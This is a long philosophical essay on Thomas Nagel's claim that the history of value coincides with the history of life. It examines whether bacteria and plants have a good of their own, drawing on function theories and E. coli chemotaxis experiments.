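# Value and life: the history of good and bad from bacteria to reflective agents

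## Nagel's history of value in four stages

Philosophers disagree about which things can be good or bad, and about whether anything would be good or bad in a universe without living things. The dispute belongs partly to metaethics, which studies what value is and what makes judgements about it true, and partly to the philosophy of biology, because one natural answer ties value to living things. Organisms thrive or sicken, and animals enjoy themselves or suffer, but stones and clouds do none of these.

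Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher best known for asking what it is like to be a bat, gave this answer a historical form in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012). He argued there that the physical sciences and Darwinian biology cannot fully explain consciousness, reasoning or value. Alan Thomas (2018), in *Intelligibility All the Way Down*, reads the book as the latest step in Nagel's campaign of some forty years against such reductions. Thomas also notes that Nagel asks what consciousness, reasoning and value each consist in and how each came to exist. Nagel's history of value, which takes up about a page, is part of his attempt to explain how value came to exist. He writes that this history "seems to coincide with the history of life".

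Nagel's history starts with the earliest organisms, which he says are the first things to have a good. This means that matters can go well or badly for them. Even a bacterium has a good "in virtue of its proper functioning, whereas a rock does not". A ruptured membrane is bad for a bacterium, but nothing goes wrong for a rock when it splits. Nagel's claim requires only that the bacterium can function well or badly, not that it has feelings or wants.

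Much later some organisms become conscious, and their experience itself can go well or badly. Some of their descendants then become self-conscious. When they have a headache, they recognise it as bad, see that as a reason to do something about it, and weigh that reason against others. Finally these creatures learn to think about reasons that do not depend only on their own good. These reasons first concern other beings like themselves, but may extend to other conscious animals and perhaps, Nagel adds, to organisms that have no experience at all. He calls the capacity to think about such reasons collective, and says elsewhere in the book that general principles of value could not be discovered without language and cultural memory.

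| What is new | Example | What going badly means |
|---|---|---|
| The organism has a good | A bacterium | It functions badly: it can no longer take in nutrients, say |
| Its life feels good or bad | A rabbit | It is in pain or afraid |
| It recognises reasons that concern its own good | A person with a headache, deciding whether to take an aspirin | The pain, now recognised as bad; or ignoring a good reason to relieve it |
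| It recognises reasons that do not depend on its own good | A driver braking for a dog | Doing someone serious harm for a slight benefit to oneself |

Only the bacterium example comes from the passage itself. The aspirin and the dog appear elsewhere in the same chapter, and the rabbit appears in a later review by Nagel. "Going badly" also changes meaning further down the table. A driver who ignores the dog makes a mistake but may not be harmed by it.

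Nagel's history includes huge quantities of pain as well as pleasure, and he does not present it as a story of progress. He also distinguishes the appearance of value from the appearance of creatures who can recognise it, so on his view the rabbit's pain was already bad before anyone existed who could think so.

### Good for, good in itself, and reasons

The word "good" has several uses in this history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) distinguishes them with four sample sentences. In "Pleasure is good," the word describes a kind of thing worth having. In "It is good that you came," it describes a state of affairs without reference to anyone who benefits, which philosophers call goodness simpliciter. "It is good for him to talk to her" specifies who benefits. In "That is a good knife," the word evaluates a thing as a member of its kind.

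Nagel's bacterium example combines the last two uses. The bacterium functions as a bacterium should, and Nagel takes this to mean that things are going well *for* it. That step needs an argument, because sharpness makes a knife a good knife, but we don't think the knife benefits. The everyday phrase "good for" doesn't supply the argument, since people also use it for things whose welfare hardly counts, such as a tan line (the encyclopedia's example). So the contrast between the bacterium and the rock has to rest on some account of proper functioning.

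"Good in itself" also has more than one meaning. It often means good apart from any results, unlike money, which is good only for what it brings. Elsewhere it means good absolutely, rather than good for someone. Nagel explains this second contrast in his 2019 review of Christine Korsgaard's *Fellow Creatures* in The New York Review of Books. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total happiness they produce, count any creature's pleasure as good absolutely. Korsgaard holds that all value is "tethered": a creature's pleasure is good for that creature and its pain is bad for it, and nothing is good without being good for someone. In *Reply to MacLean, Schapiro, and Wallace*, she argues that nothing is important without being important to someone, and concludes that there is no point of view from which to rank the subjects for whom things are good.

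Nagel draws a further contrast in *Mind and Cosmos* when he writes that pleasure and pain are good and bad in themselves. He says that pain is really bad, "and not just something we hate", meaning that its badness is not merely a projection of our dislike. Saying that a bacterium has a good is a different claim. It means that things can go well for the bacterium, and does not imply that its thriving makes the universe a better place.

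A reason for action, in Nagel's usage, is an ordinary fact that counts in favour of doing something. The fact that aspirin will cure your headache, for example, counts in favour of your taking some, or of my giving you some. The last two stages of the history therefore require a new kind of creature, one that can see what such facts count in favour of. They require no new kind of object, since the headache and the aspirin already exist.

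In "The Limits of Objectivity", a set of lectures from 1979 printed in *The Tanner Lectures on Human Values*, Nagel distinguishes agent-neutral from agent-relative reasons. If anyone at all has reason to want less wretchedness in the world, that reason is agent-neutral, because one can state it without mentioning whose reason it is. If each person has reason to want what is in his or her own interest, that reason is agent-relative. For example, when something would help Jones and hurt Smith, Jones has a reason to want it and Smith has the same general reason to want it not to happen. Nagel counts both kinds of reason as objective, because an outsider can understand both. Reasons that don't depend on one's own good can also be agent-relative, so the final stage of the history is not the same as the discovery of agent-neutral reasons. A reason to keep one's promises need not depend on one's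 own good, but each person has it with regard to his or her own promises.

### Realism and subjectivism

Nagel tells his history as a value realist, someone who thinks that some evaluative truths hold independently of anyone's attitudes. Subjectivism is the rival view that evaluative truths depend on the desires, attitudes or responses of the creatures doing the valuing.

Subjectivism is appealing when applied to tastes in ice cream. If one person likes chocolate and another prefers vanilla, they differ without disagreeing, an example used in NHPR's *Arguing The Nature Of Values* (2012), a commentary on Nagel's book. No serious subjectivist thinks morality is that simple, and the versions Nagel considers descend from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. They hold that a value judgement is true if it matches what our motives, including a sentiment of impartial benevolence,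 would yield after calm and fully informed reflection. People can therefore be wrong about what is good. A sophisticated subjectivist can even say that infanticide would still be wrong if everyone approved of it, because our present, considered attitudes condemn it in that imagined case as well.

Realists and subjectivists also agree about a good deal. Nagel, a realist, accepts that pain wouldn't be bad if we didn't mind it, because then it wouldn't be pain. The two sides disagree about experiences that are not present, such as next year's pain or a stranger's, about how to weigh conflicting values, and about things other than experiences. On these questions, subjectivists think the right answer depends on our dispositions, while realists think our dispositions are right or wrong depending on whether they fit the right answer.

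Nagel writes that realists and subjectivists disagree about "the order of normative explanation", not "the contents of the universe", so a realist need not believe that values are extra objects beyond physics. In his example, a driver should brake because otherwise the car will hit a dog. That ordinary fact counts in favour of braking because avoiding grievous harm to a sentient creature, one that can feel, counts in favour of doing something. The subjectivist goes on to explain this general truth by facts about human motivation, while the realist stops there and holds that it is true in its own right.

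Nagel defends stopping there, though it can look like a refusal to answer. He argues that if there is any truth at all, some truths need no further ground, and that philosophers have always disagreed about which ones. Idealists have thought it obvious that physical facts must be grounded in experience, and materialists have thought it obvious that mental facts must be grounded in behaviour or physiology. Anyone who insists that a reason must really be something else is taking a side in the same kind of dispute.

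This is a good reply to J. L. Mackie's familiar objection that objective values would be "queer" objects, unlike anything else in the universe. Mises Daily's *Moral Realism vs. Evolutionary Biology?*, a sympathetic review, concludes that Nagel has shown the objection to rest on a misunderstanding. That seems right as far as objects are concerned, but it is harder to explain how evolved animals could have come to know such truths. Nagel concedes to the philosopher Sharon Street that a Darwinian account of our moral faculties gives no reason to expect them to track values that are independent of our attitudes. Street therefore gives up realism, while Nagel concludes that the Darwinian account is incomplete, which many readers have been unwilling to accept.

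The defence also does not establish that value truths are among those that need no ground. Nagel acknowledges this, saying that no crucial experiment could settle the matter, that subjectivism is coherent, and that the choice depends on which view makes better sense of evaluative thought as a whole. Reitsma (2014), in *The Peculiar Flavor of Nagel's Metaethics*, remarks that critics have found the book both unhinged and unconvinced of its own ideas, and there are grounds for both complaints. Nagel finds it glaringly obvious that pleasure is good and pain is bad, but he offers much of what he builds on these claims as conjecture.

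The choice between realism and subjectivism affects where the history can begin. Nagel says that on a subjectivist view, value starts from desires and inclinations, which are facts of animal and human psychology. A bacterium has none, so its condition could matter only once some other creature came to care about it. Realism allows its condition to matter before then, but doesn't imply that it does. A realist may hold that pain is bad whatever anyone thinks of it and still deny that anything can be good or bad for an organism that feels nothing.

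It is also puzzling that something true in its own right should have a history. The puzzle eases once we separate truths about value from the things they are about. Pain came into being with the first animal, but the truth that pain is bad need not have. Nagel himself calls life a condition of the "instantiation" of value, meaning the existence of actual cases of it. According to *Reflections of a Moral Realist* (Setiya 2023), Nagel argues in his later book *Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, and Moral Progress* that some moral truths, such as the existence of universal human rights, became true only once people could make sense of them. The four stages do not depend on this much stronger claim.

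### Five claims in one passage

In *Explaining Value*, Lott (2014) summarizes Nagel's position as the view that value enters the world with life, that value is coextensive with life, and that different kinds of normative reality go with different forms of life. This is a fair report of Nagel's conclusion, but it omits most of his caution. It also combines claims that could be true or false independently of each other, and Nagel makes five of them.

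One claim in Nagel's history is that value begins when life begins. Another is that new kinds of value, and then the recognition of value, appear in a certain order. The order can be right even if the starting date is wrong. Someone who thinks nothing mattered before the first animal felt pain can reject the bacterial stage and accept the rest of the history.

The sufficiency claim is that being alive is enough for having a good. It covers every organism, however simple, and the bacterium is its test case. The necessity claim is that there is no value without life. Nagel's example of the rock does little to support it, because one lifeless thing without a good of its own doesn't show that nothing lifeless has any value. Realism doesn't imply the necessity claim either. In the Tanner lectures, Nagel thought it conceivable that some things have value even if no beings exist who could take an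 interest in them, and he named Plato and G. E. Moore as philosophers who believed in reasons based on such value.

If sufficiency and necessity are both true, value and life have the same extent, so they began together. The converse does not follow, because value and life could have begun together even if some later organisms had no good or some later lifeless things had value. Necessity may also be true when sufficiency is false, for example if only conscious creatures have a good and only living things are conscious.

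Nagel's remaining claim is that what is good depends on the form of life. What is good for human beings depends in the first instance on human appetites, emotions, capacities and bonds, and if we were more like bees or lions, very different things would seem good to us. One can accept this without deciding whether bacteria have a good or whether a lifeless world could contain value.

Nagel also suggests, "without positive conviction", that value is part of the explanation of why there is life at all. None of the five claims entails this sixth idea, and Lott argues that even someone who shares Nagel's realism and his hostility to reductive explanation need not accept it.

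He is also cautious about the five claims themselves, though less conspicuously. He opens the passage by warning that nothing in this domain is obvious, and he restricts himself to the history of value "so far as we are aware of it". He says that value is "probably coextensive with life", and only "in the broadest sense". Most of these qualifications concern the organisms at the bottom of the table. He writes that the variety of real value is as rich as the variety of forms of life, "or at least of conscious life". At the start of the chapter he says that the existence of value clearly depends on consciousness and cognition, because so much of what is valuable involves conscious experience. Read strictly, that sentence excludes the bacterium he introduces twenty pages later, though a more charitable reading is that he was thinking there of value in human life. On either reading, he is far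 more confident that pain is bad than that a microbe has a good.

Nagel deliberately leaves open how much of this value human beings have any reason to care about. He doubts that only conscious lives give us reasons, and mentions an old tree cut down for fun, but he doesn't say how far such reasons reach. His realism allows him to leave this open. Because some reasons are agent-relative, something can be objectively good in one creature's life without giving another creature a reason to act. A person could therefore accept everything Nagel says about the bacterium and still have no reason to help it.

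## What it means for a living thing to have a good

Nagel says that a bacterium has a good, while other philosophers speak of its "interests" or of "a good of its own", often in an equally thin sense. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, takes both phrases to mean only that things can benefit or harm the entity, which leaves open whether it has a mind. Joel Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, used the Taj Mahal to show what it is to lack a good. Some people may have a duty to maintain it, but they do so for the sake of a nation's pride or the pleasure of art lovers, because the building has no sake of its own.

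Does a bacterium have a good of its own, as a dog does, or does it lack one, like the Taj Mahal? To answer this, we need to distinguish a thing's good from being a good specimen, being useful to us, and getting what it wants. A good specimen meets the standards for its kind, but this may not benefit it. For example, a bulldog can win prizes for a flat face that makes it hard to breathe. The sweetest corn might breed poorly, so a trait that is useful to cooks may not be good for the plant. And a dog may want chocolate, which is poisonous to dogs.

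A thing is morally considerable if moral agents must take its good into account for its own sake. Moosavi points out that having a good is at best necessary for moral considerability, not sufficient. Acid could therefore be bad for a fungus even if no one has to consider that when deciding what to do.

| | Can it be a good one of its kind? | Is it useful to us? | Does it have desires? | Does it have a good? | Is it morally considerable? |
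|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Only as something else, such as a paving stone | Sometimes | No | No | Very few think so |
| Car | Yes, as transport | Yes | No | Nearly everyone says no | Nearly everyone says no |
| Dandelion in a lawn | Yes | No, it is a nuisance | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Sweet corn that breeds poorly | Yes as food, no as a plant | Yes | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Bacterium | Yes | Some are, others kill us | No | Disputed | Disputed |
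| Dog | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes | Nearly everyone says yes |

The answers in the last three columns are the same for the dandelion, the corn and the bacterium. Philosophers mostly argue about plants, but most of what they say applies to bacteria too.

### Good as a so-and-so

Part of the difficulty lies in the word "good". The British philosopher Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that it works like "big" and not like "red". If you can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together you can work out that it is a red car. You could not work out in this way that it is a good car, because there is no separate fact of its being good for one of you to notice. Geach calls adjectives like "red" predicative and adjectives like "good" attributive. He concludes that a thing can be good or bad only as a thing of some kind, such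 as a car, and that the standard depends on the kind.

Different features make a knife good and a stomach good, but that doesn't make goodness a matter of taste. Once we know what a knife is, the standard for a good one doesn't depend on who likes knives. Geach compares "good" with "the square of". Each number has a definite square, even though there is no single number that we can multiply every number by to get its square.

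The same corn plant can therefore be a good vegetable and a poor maize plant without contradiction. The word "rock" sets no standard, so a rock that splits hasn't failed at being a rock. "Bacterium" seems closer to "stomach", because we can say what a working bacterium does and recognise one that has stopped doing it.

This is still only an account of what it is to be good *as* a bacterium, and Nagel needs an account of what is good *for* the bacterium. To adapt one of Geach's examples, someone may be good as a burglar without that skill being good for him.

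### Why a weed's good can conflict with ours

Korsgaard (2020), in *The Origin of the Good and Our Animal Nature*, distinguishes two senses of "good". A thing is evaluatively good when it is fit to do its job, as a car is if it handles well and doesn't waste petrol. A final good is something worth having or pursuing for its own sake, and we are usually talking about someone's final good when we ask what is good for that person. It puzzles her that we use the same word for both, since we judge a car by its function and a life doesn't seem to have one.

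Her solution comes from Aristotle. On his account, a living thing is matter organised so as to maintain that same organisation, which it does by feeding and reproducing. Each kind of thing does this in its own way, and a dandelion's way includes spreading its seeds on the wind. The dandelion's function is simply to keep living that kind of life, and nobody has to have designed it to do so. Both senses of "good" then concern functioning well. Evaluative goodness is having the properties that enable a thing to function well, and the final good is actually functioning well, in conditions that allow it. A dandelion with sound roots in a crack of dry concrete has evaluative goodness but lacks the final good, because it is too dry there for it to function well.

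This explains why an organism's good can conflict with ours. Korsgaard imagines gardeners noticing with regret that their fertiliser is as good for the weeds as for the grass. The standard for a weed is whether it keeps its own kind of life going, regardless of what the gardeners want from the lawn. A car's function comes entirely from our need to get about, so the car's good can't conflict with ours. We do talk about extending a car's life, but Korsgaard thinks this is because we like cars that last, and so come to think of them as if they were organisms.

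In his 2023 blog post *Is Animal Liberation Speciesist?*, Joseph Moore offers the same contrast as proof that living things literally have interests. He says that what is good for a lethal bacterium is plainly bad for us, whereas nothing like that is true of his laptop. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied in the comments with the example of a laptop that contains instructions for unleashing a pandemic. Leaving it out in the rain, he said, would be good for the world but still bad for the laptop. Moore answered that the rain would be bad for the laptop only in the sense that it would be bad for someone else, such as the user who wants the pandemic.

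Moore seems right about the laptop, but his answer changes the test. Conflict with our interests proves little by itself about whether a thing has a good of its own, since a landmine can work perfectly while harming whoever steps on it. A better test is whether the standard still applies when we set aside everybody's purposes, as the dandelion's does and the laptop's apparently doesn't.

That difference is real, but it shows only that the dandelion has a standard of its own, not that meeting the standard benefits the dandelion. Chappell's deeper complaint is about benefit. He thinks "good for the plant" is short for "good for some function we have in mind, such as growing", and that plants no more have a "sake" than laptops do. Korsgaard ends up closer to Chappell than her remarks on weeds suggest. She reserves final goods for creatures that can experience their own condition as good, so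 on her view a dandelion can be healthy but has no final good.

### Feinberg and Singer against plant interests

Feinberg had denied that plants have a good nearly fifty years before this exchange. He held that a creature without interests has no good of its own, and that interests are made up of desires and aims. He argued that desire requires something like a belief, because to want a thing, a creature must think the thing has some feature it is looking for or will lead to something else it wants. Trees have no beliefs, so they have no desires and no interests. Dogs do have interests, because they have appetites and rudimentary purposes, and their welfare consists in satisfying these together.

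Feinberg then had to explain why we say that things are good for plants, that plants have needs, and that they flourish. He observed that we also call certain paints good or bad for the walls of a house, without thinking that the walls have a welfare. "Need" has two senses. A car needs petrol in the sense that it won't run without it, but "it is no tragedy for it if it runs out". A child needs a meal in the sense that going without would harm the child. Feinberg thought a tree needs water in the first sense. "Flourish" originally meant to bear flowers, and people later extended it to human beings as a metaphor. He thought it was a mistake to apply the metaphor back to flowers and conclude that they have interests. Gardeners pinch off dead blooms so that a bush will produce new ones instead of seed. They say the bush is flourishing, even though they have frustrated its own tendency to produce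 seed.

Feinberg's account works for garden flowers and sweet corn, but it works poorly for dandelions. He writes that human interests assign plants their functions, which can't be true of a dandelion on an island that nobody visits. He concedes in a footnote that we speak of weeds flourishing, when usually no human interest flourishes with them, and he attributes this to irony or to a habit of treating plants as if they had minds. But gardeners who regret that their fertiliser makes the weeds flourish aren't being ironic.

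The argument from desire doesn't need these claims, but it has its own weakness. Feinberg explains why the Taj Mahal has no good by listing what it lacks, from conscious wishes down to "latent tendencies, direction of growth, and natural fulfillments". Plants have the last three. Yet a few pages later he says that having a good requires beliefs. He may be right that it requires something so mental, but that is exactly what his opponents dispute.

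The philosopher Peter Singer, in *The Environment*, a chapter of *Practical Ethics* (1993), treats talk of plants pursuing their own good as a metaphor that some philosophers have mistaken for a literal truth. In his view, we might as well say that a river strives to reach the sea, or that the good of a guided missile is to blow itself up along with its target. He is milder in a passage quoted in Sagoff's *Animal Liberation & Env Ethics*, which holds that only a being with subjective experiences can have interests "in the full sense". This suggests that a tree might have interests in some lesser sense.

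These are two different denials. If the talk is figurative, "water is good for the tree" is strictly false. If it uses "good" in another sense, the sentence is true, and the remaining question is whether that sort of good matters. The second denial is milder and easier to defend, because neither the river nor the missile is much like a tree. A river that dries up isn't faulty, and a missile can be faulty only because somebody built it to hit something, but a tree with rotten roots is badly off whatever anybody wanted from it.

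### Perfection, welfare and health

Another possible sense of "good for the tree" is that it contributes to the tree's welfare. The Canadian philosopher Wayne Sumner argued in 1996 that welfare is how well a life is going for the individual whose life it is. Any theory of welfare has to account for the phrase "for the individual". Theories that base welfare on the individual's own attitudes can do so easily, since the attitudes supply a point of view from which things go well or badly. A theory that leaves attitudes out needs some other explanation, and Sumner did not think anyone had provided one.

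He applied this to environmental philosophers who base an organism's welfare on its functions or natural capacities. Robin Attfield, for example, had said in 1981 that a thing's flourishing involves developing the capacities essential to its species. Sumner replied that this describes perfection, meaning excellence as a member of a kind, and that a life can rate higher for perfection than for welfare. In his example, someone looks back on a long life, proud of having developed her talents to a high level, but wishes she had got more out of it and had spent more time just hanging around.

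Korsgaard's contrast between organisms and artefacts doesn't answer this criticism, because the criticism doesn't depend on any comparison with cars or laptops. Even if the standards for a dandelion are the dandelion's own, they may still be standards of excellence rather than of what is good for the dandelion. A rock's weight also belongs to the rock, and nobody concludes that weight is good for rocks.

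The philosopher Antoine Dussault strengthened the case in 2018 with examples of animals whose normal functioning harms them. A honeybee usually dies after using her sting. If her sting doesn't work, she is defective, but she may well live longer and suffer less. Salmon that swim upriver to spawn usually die soon afterwards, so a salmon that stayed at sea because its homing sense failed would be defective but probably better off. If bees and salmon can feel, as these examples assume, then functioning properly is not the same as faring well, even though the two usually go together.

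Dussault therefore agreed with Sumner that function-based accounts are not accounts of welfare, but he argued that they describe health rather than perfection, as Sumner had held. "Perfection" suggests merit or virtue, which we admire in an agent, whereas a failing root or a blocked gut is something an organism undergoes. In people too, something can harm health without reducing welfare. Someone who is certain of never wanting children might catch a disease whose only effect is sterility. The disease damages that person's health, but it could improve their life by removing the need for contraception.

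Dussault proposes that "good for" sometimes means good for a thing's welfare and sometimes good for its health, and that with plants and bacteria it means health. This answers the objection that plants and bacteria have a good only in a metaphorical sense. Biologists who study diseases of wheat mean "disease" literally, and a theory on which plants can't literally be sick is mistaken. A drawback is that a dandelion no longer has the same kind of good as a dog. The proposal also assumes that we can define health in purely biological terms. Some philosophers of medicine define it partly by welfare, and if they are right, Dussault's two senses are not distinct.

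If healthy functioning includes reproduction, corn that breeds poorly is defective. With the salmon, we could compare the fish's health with how it was faring, and the two conflicted. On Sumner's view, corn doesn't fare well or badly in any sense separate from its health, so we can say that the plant works badly but can't ask whether it is worse off.

### From "good for the bacterium" to "value in the world"

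Some bacteria live on methane, and Moore gives methane as an example of something good for them. If he is right, does it follow that the world contains value?

The conclusion follows if "value" only means that some things are good for others. But then it adds nothing to the premise, which, as Moore accepts, may be a plain description. He says that knowing direct sunlight is good for a houseplant doesn't show him at all whether he should move the plant into the sun.

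To reach a stronger conclusion, we have to add the missing premise, which is something like *if a thing is good for an organism, that counts in favour of the organism's having it*. Biocentrists, who hold that every living thing deserves moral consideration, accept this premise or something stronger. The best known of them, Paul Taylor, argued in 1986 that we should respect every organism as pursuing a good of its own. Dussault accepts the premise tentatively. He finds it plausible that having health is enough to make a thing a candidate for moral consideration, but admits that he hasn't shown this.

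Singer argues that it isn't enough that we can properly ascribe interests to trees or ecosystems, because the interests must also be morally significant. He tests for this by asking what it is like for the thing to have its interest go unsatisfied. That question has an answer for a drowning possum, even if "horrible" is the best we can do, but it has none for a drowning tree. This is a fair test for suffering, but using it as the test for everything that matters assumes that only experience matters, which biocentrists reject.

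A stronger premise is that if a thing is good for an organism, the world is better because the organism has it. Geach thought such claims made no sense, because the noun "event" is too empty to provide a standard for judging events good or bad. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god, but Geach says it is meaningless to ask whether it was a good or bad *event*. By the same reasoning, the arrival of methane is good for the bacterium, and there is no further question about whether it is a good thing. Korsgaard also rejects the premise, though not on grammatical grounds. She ties all value to creatures that value their own condition, and a bacterium presumably isn't one.

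Geach's critics reply that a person can think a nuclear missile is bad without thinking it is defective as a missile. That seems right, and if so, the stronger premise at least makes sense, though it would still need an argument.

Nagel's first stage doesn't require the stronger premise. Whether it requires the weaker one depends on what he means by including the bacterium in a history of *value*. If he means only that something could, for the first time, be in good or bad condition by its own standards, then even Singer, on his milder view, could accept the first stage. If he means that something had begun to matter, he needs the weaker premise, and the bacterium's proper functioning doesn't establish it.

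## How functioning could fix what is good for a bacterium

Nagel writes that a bacterium has a good "in virtue of its proper functioning", but he does not explain what proper functioning is or how it could make anything good for the bacterium. Philosophers of biology have several theories of function, and some environmental philosophers have tried to build a theory of benefit on them. These theories are easier to test with a real bacterium in mind. The one biologists know best is *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut.

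### How *E. coli* steers

An *E. coli* cell is about two micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long and swims by rotating thin, rigid filaments called flagella. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* reports six to eight per cell. When the flagella turn counterclockwise, they gather into a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line, which biologists call a run. When they turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles in place, ending up pointed in a new direction. A run lasts about a second on average, and a tumble about a tenth of a second. *Modeling E. coli Tumbles by Rotational Diffusion* gives a typical speed of 20 micrometres a second, or about ten body lengths.

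Howard Berg and Douglas Brown published tracks of single cells in 1972. One of these, which the biologist Thomas Lecuit reproduces in his 2021–22 lecture course *Cellular Motility*, shows an ordinary cell making 26 runs in just under thirty seconds. More recently, *High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope* followed 2,551 cells of the same strain and found somewhat different values, with runs of about 0.64 seconds, tumbles of about 0.19 seconds and an average speed of 40 micrometres a second. The higher speed is probably due to differences in the liquids the cells grew and swam in.

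The cell can't aim. It has little control over which way it points after a tumble, and collisions with water molecules can turn it by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds. It steers by changing how soon it tumbles:

1. Receptors on its surface bind molecules of an attractant, such as a sugar or the amino acid serine.
2. If the concentration has risen over the last few seconds, a chemical signal inside the cell makes clockwise rotation less likely.
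3. The next tumble therefore comes later, and the cell keeps going in a direction that was taking it towards the attractant.
4. If the concentration is falling, the cell tumbles sooner and sets off in some other direction.

According to *Biased reorientation in the chemotaxis of peritrichous bacteria Salmonella enterica serovar Typhimurium*, earlier studies of many cells found that runs towards an attractant last about 1.5 times as long as runs away from it. Suppose a cell moves only straight towards or straight away from a source of sugar, in runs of 1.2 and 0.8 seconds respectively. At 20 micrometres a second, it gains 24 micrometres and then loses 16, so each pair of runs brings it four body lengths closer. The advantage holds on average, but some of the *Salmonella* cells tracked individually for that study showed no difference in run length.

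Biologists call this chemotaxis. *E. coli* also uses it to swim away from potentially harmful chemicals such as alcohols and fatty acids, according to the University of Utah's *An overview of E. coli chemotaxis*.

### Attractants that are not food

In 1969 the American biochemist Julius Adler showed that the chemicals that attract a bacterium are not always the ones that nourish it. At the time, many biologists believed that bacteria respond to the energy they get from a chemical, and Adler wanted to know whether they respond to the chemical itself.

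In these experiments, which Lecuit also reproduces, Adler filled a fine glass tube with a solution of the chemical, put its open end into a suspension of bacteria for an hour, then counted how many had swum in. About 3,000 entered even when the tube contained no attractant. Glucose, at its most effective concentration, drew in 187,000 more. Glycerol drew in no extra bacteria, although *E. coli* can live on it as its only source of carbon and energy. Serine was a strong attractant, but pyruvate, which the cell makes from serine and readily burns, was not.

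Adler also tested two mutant strains that could not metabolise the sugar galactose. One had mutations in all three genes needed to do so, and the other lacked those genes. Both still swam strongly towards galactose. Other mutants were not attracted to a chemical that they could metabolise. Adler concluded that the cells have receptors for the attractants themselves. Biologists have since found that *E. coli* also has receptors that respond to changes in its own energy supply, but this doesn't change the result for galactose.

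So an ordinary cell can feed on glycerol but isn't attracted to it, and the mutant is attracted to galactose even though it can't feed on it. If being fed is good for a bacterium, we can't find out what is good for it just by watching where it goes.

Krude (2025), in *Valuation*, imagines a bacterium in a worse position than Adler's mutants, because it can digest only sucrose and detect only a similar sugar, trehalose. Krude points out that its pursuit of trehalose has the usual marks of goal-directed behaviour. It heads for trehalose from different starting points and copes with obstacles. It doesn't pursue sucrose, though it needs sucrose to survive.

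To solve this, Krude proposes two kinds of value. Sucrose has value in relation to the bacterium's survival, and trehalose has value from the bacterium's own point of view. The second kind comes from enactivism, a school which holds that living things make parts of their surroundings significant by how they interact with them. It may describe what the bacterium pursues, but it doesn't show that trehalose benefits the bacterium. When a bacterium starves in a cloud of trehalose, something has gone wrong, and the obvious explanation is that its receptors have failed to lead it to food, as they are supposed to.

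### The function argument

Biocentrists rely on this idea of what parts are supposed to do. Moosavi calls their reasoning the Function Argument, and its simplest version has a single premise:

- All living organisms are goal-directed, functionally organised systems.
- Therefore, all living organisms have a good of their own.

In 1978 Kenneth Goodpaster appealed to plants' "obvious tendencies to maintain and heal themselves". In a bacterium, the flagella are for swimming, the receptors for finding food and the membrane for keeping the contents together. What helps these parts do their jobs is good for the bacterium, and what prevents this is bad for it.

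Moosavi finds two inferences in the detailed version of the argument by the American philosopher John Basl. Basl infers from the functions of the parts that the organism has ends, and from its ends that it has a good. Whether either inference works depends on what a function is. A theory of function has to count swimming as a function of flagella, but not their very slight warming of the surrounding water, because nobody would call a flagellum faulty for warming the water less. The theory also has to allow for malfunction, in which a part has a function but fails to perform it.

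### What natural selection preserved

Larry Wright argued in 1973 that to state a thing's function is to explain why the thing is there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed this approach into the selected-effect account, on which a trait's function is the effect that led natural selection to preserve it. Ancestral bacteria whose receptors led them to sugar presumably got more food and left more descendants, which is why today's bacteria have such receptors. Selection did not preserve the receptors for warming the water, so that is not their function. A receptor damaged by mutation has the same ancestry as a working one, so it has the same function and is malfunctioning when it fails to perform it.

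Basl turns this into a definition of benefit. A thing is good for a nonsentient organism if and only if it promotes one of the organism's ends, and bad for it if and only if it frustrates one. Something is an end of the organism when its ancestors underwent selection for it at the level of individual organisms. Basl defines ends directly by selection, without mentioning functions, to avoid the dispute over what "function" means. He argues that the definition isn't arbitrary, that it doesn't reduce the organism's good to anyone else's interests, and that it explains why the good is good *for* the organism, since the ends are its own.

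For an ordinary cell, the definition sensibly implies that glucose is good, because getting food is one of the cell's ends. For Adler's mutant, the answer depends on how we describe the end. Selection favoured approaching galactose because galactose fed the cells. If approaching galactose is itself an end, reaching it is good for the mutant, even though the mutant can't use it. If the end is only to obtain energy, reaching galactose does the mutant no good. The second answer is surely right, but both descriptions fit the history of selection, so Basl needs a further reason to describe the end as obtaining energy.

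Basl also has to decide what kind of selection counts. In 1967 John Armstrong, Adler and Margaret Dahl set out to obtain bacteria that could swim but not steer. In their paper, another of those in Lecuit's lecture, they describe letting bacteria spread across a plate and moving some of those that stayed at the centre to a fresh plate. They did this ten times, which selected for staying put. Read literally, Basl's definition implies that the resulting bacteria have two ends, staying put and the much older one of finding food. Swimming to food at the edge of the plate would then be both good and bad for them. Basl could count only natural selection, but Moosavi objects to a similar restriction by Gary Varner, another biocentrist, arguing that the type of selection seems irrelevant to whether a thing has a good.

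Moosavi's main objection would apply even if Basl settled these details. A trait's past effects may explain why the trait exists now, but it doesn't follow that those effects are good for anyone. A thing that has an end also need not benefit from it. Eyes are for seeing, but the person benefits, not the eyes. An exercise routine is meant to make someone fitter, but the routine doesn't benefit. Basl's inference seems natural because he applies it to whole organisms, which we already tend to think of as beneficiaries. The flagellum has a history of selection too, and that history doesn't explain why the cell should benefit from the swimming and the flagellum should not.

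### What keeps the cell going

In 2009, Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno set out the organisational account, which defines a part's function as its current contribution to a system that maintains itself and, in doing so, maintains the part. Flagella carry the cell to sugar, and the cell uses energy from the sugar to make proteins, including those in its flagella. The account also requires that the system's activity be necessary for its own continued existence (closure) and that different parts contribute in different ways (differentiation).

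If we base benefit on this account, a thing is good for a bacterium when it helps this process continue. Heylighen (2026) defends a view of this kind in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, holding that "good" originally means what helps a living system keep producing itself, and "bad" means what threatens this. On this view, galactose is not good for the mutant, and we can conclude this without deciding how to describe its ancestors' success.

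The two accounts also differ on bacteria that can't steer. One of the mutants that Armstrong and his colleagues isolated swam at random but grew at a normal rate under several conditions. In a well-stirred broth, where food is everywhere, steering doesn't help. It is hard to say on the organisational account that anything is going wrong for this mutant while it stays in the broth, but on the selected-effect account it is malfunctioning, though harmlessly.

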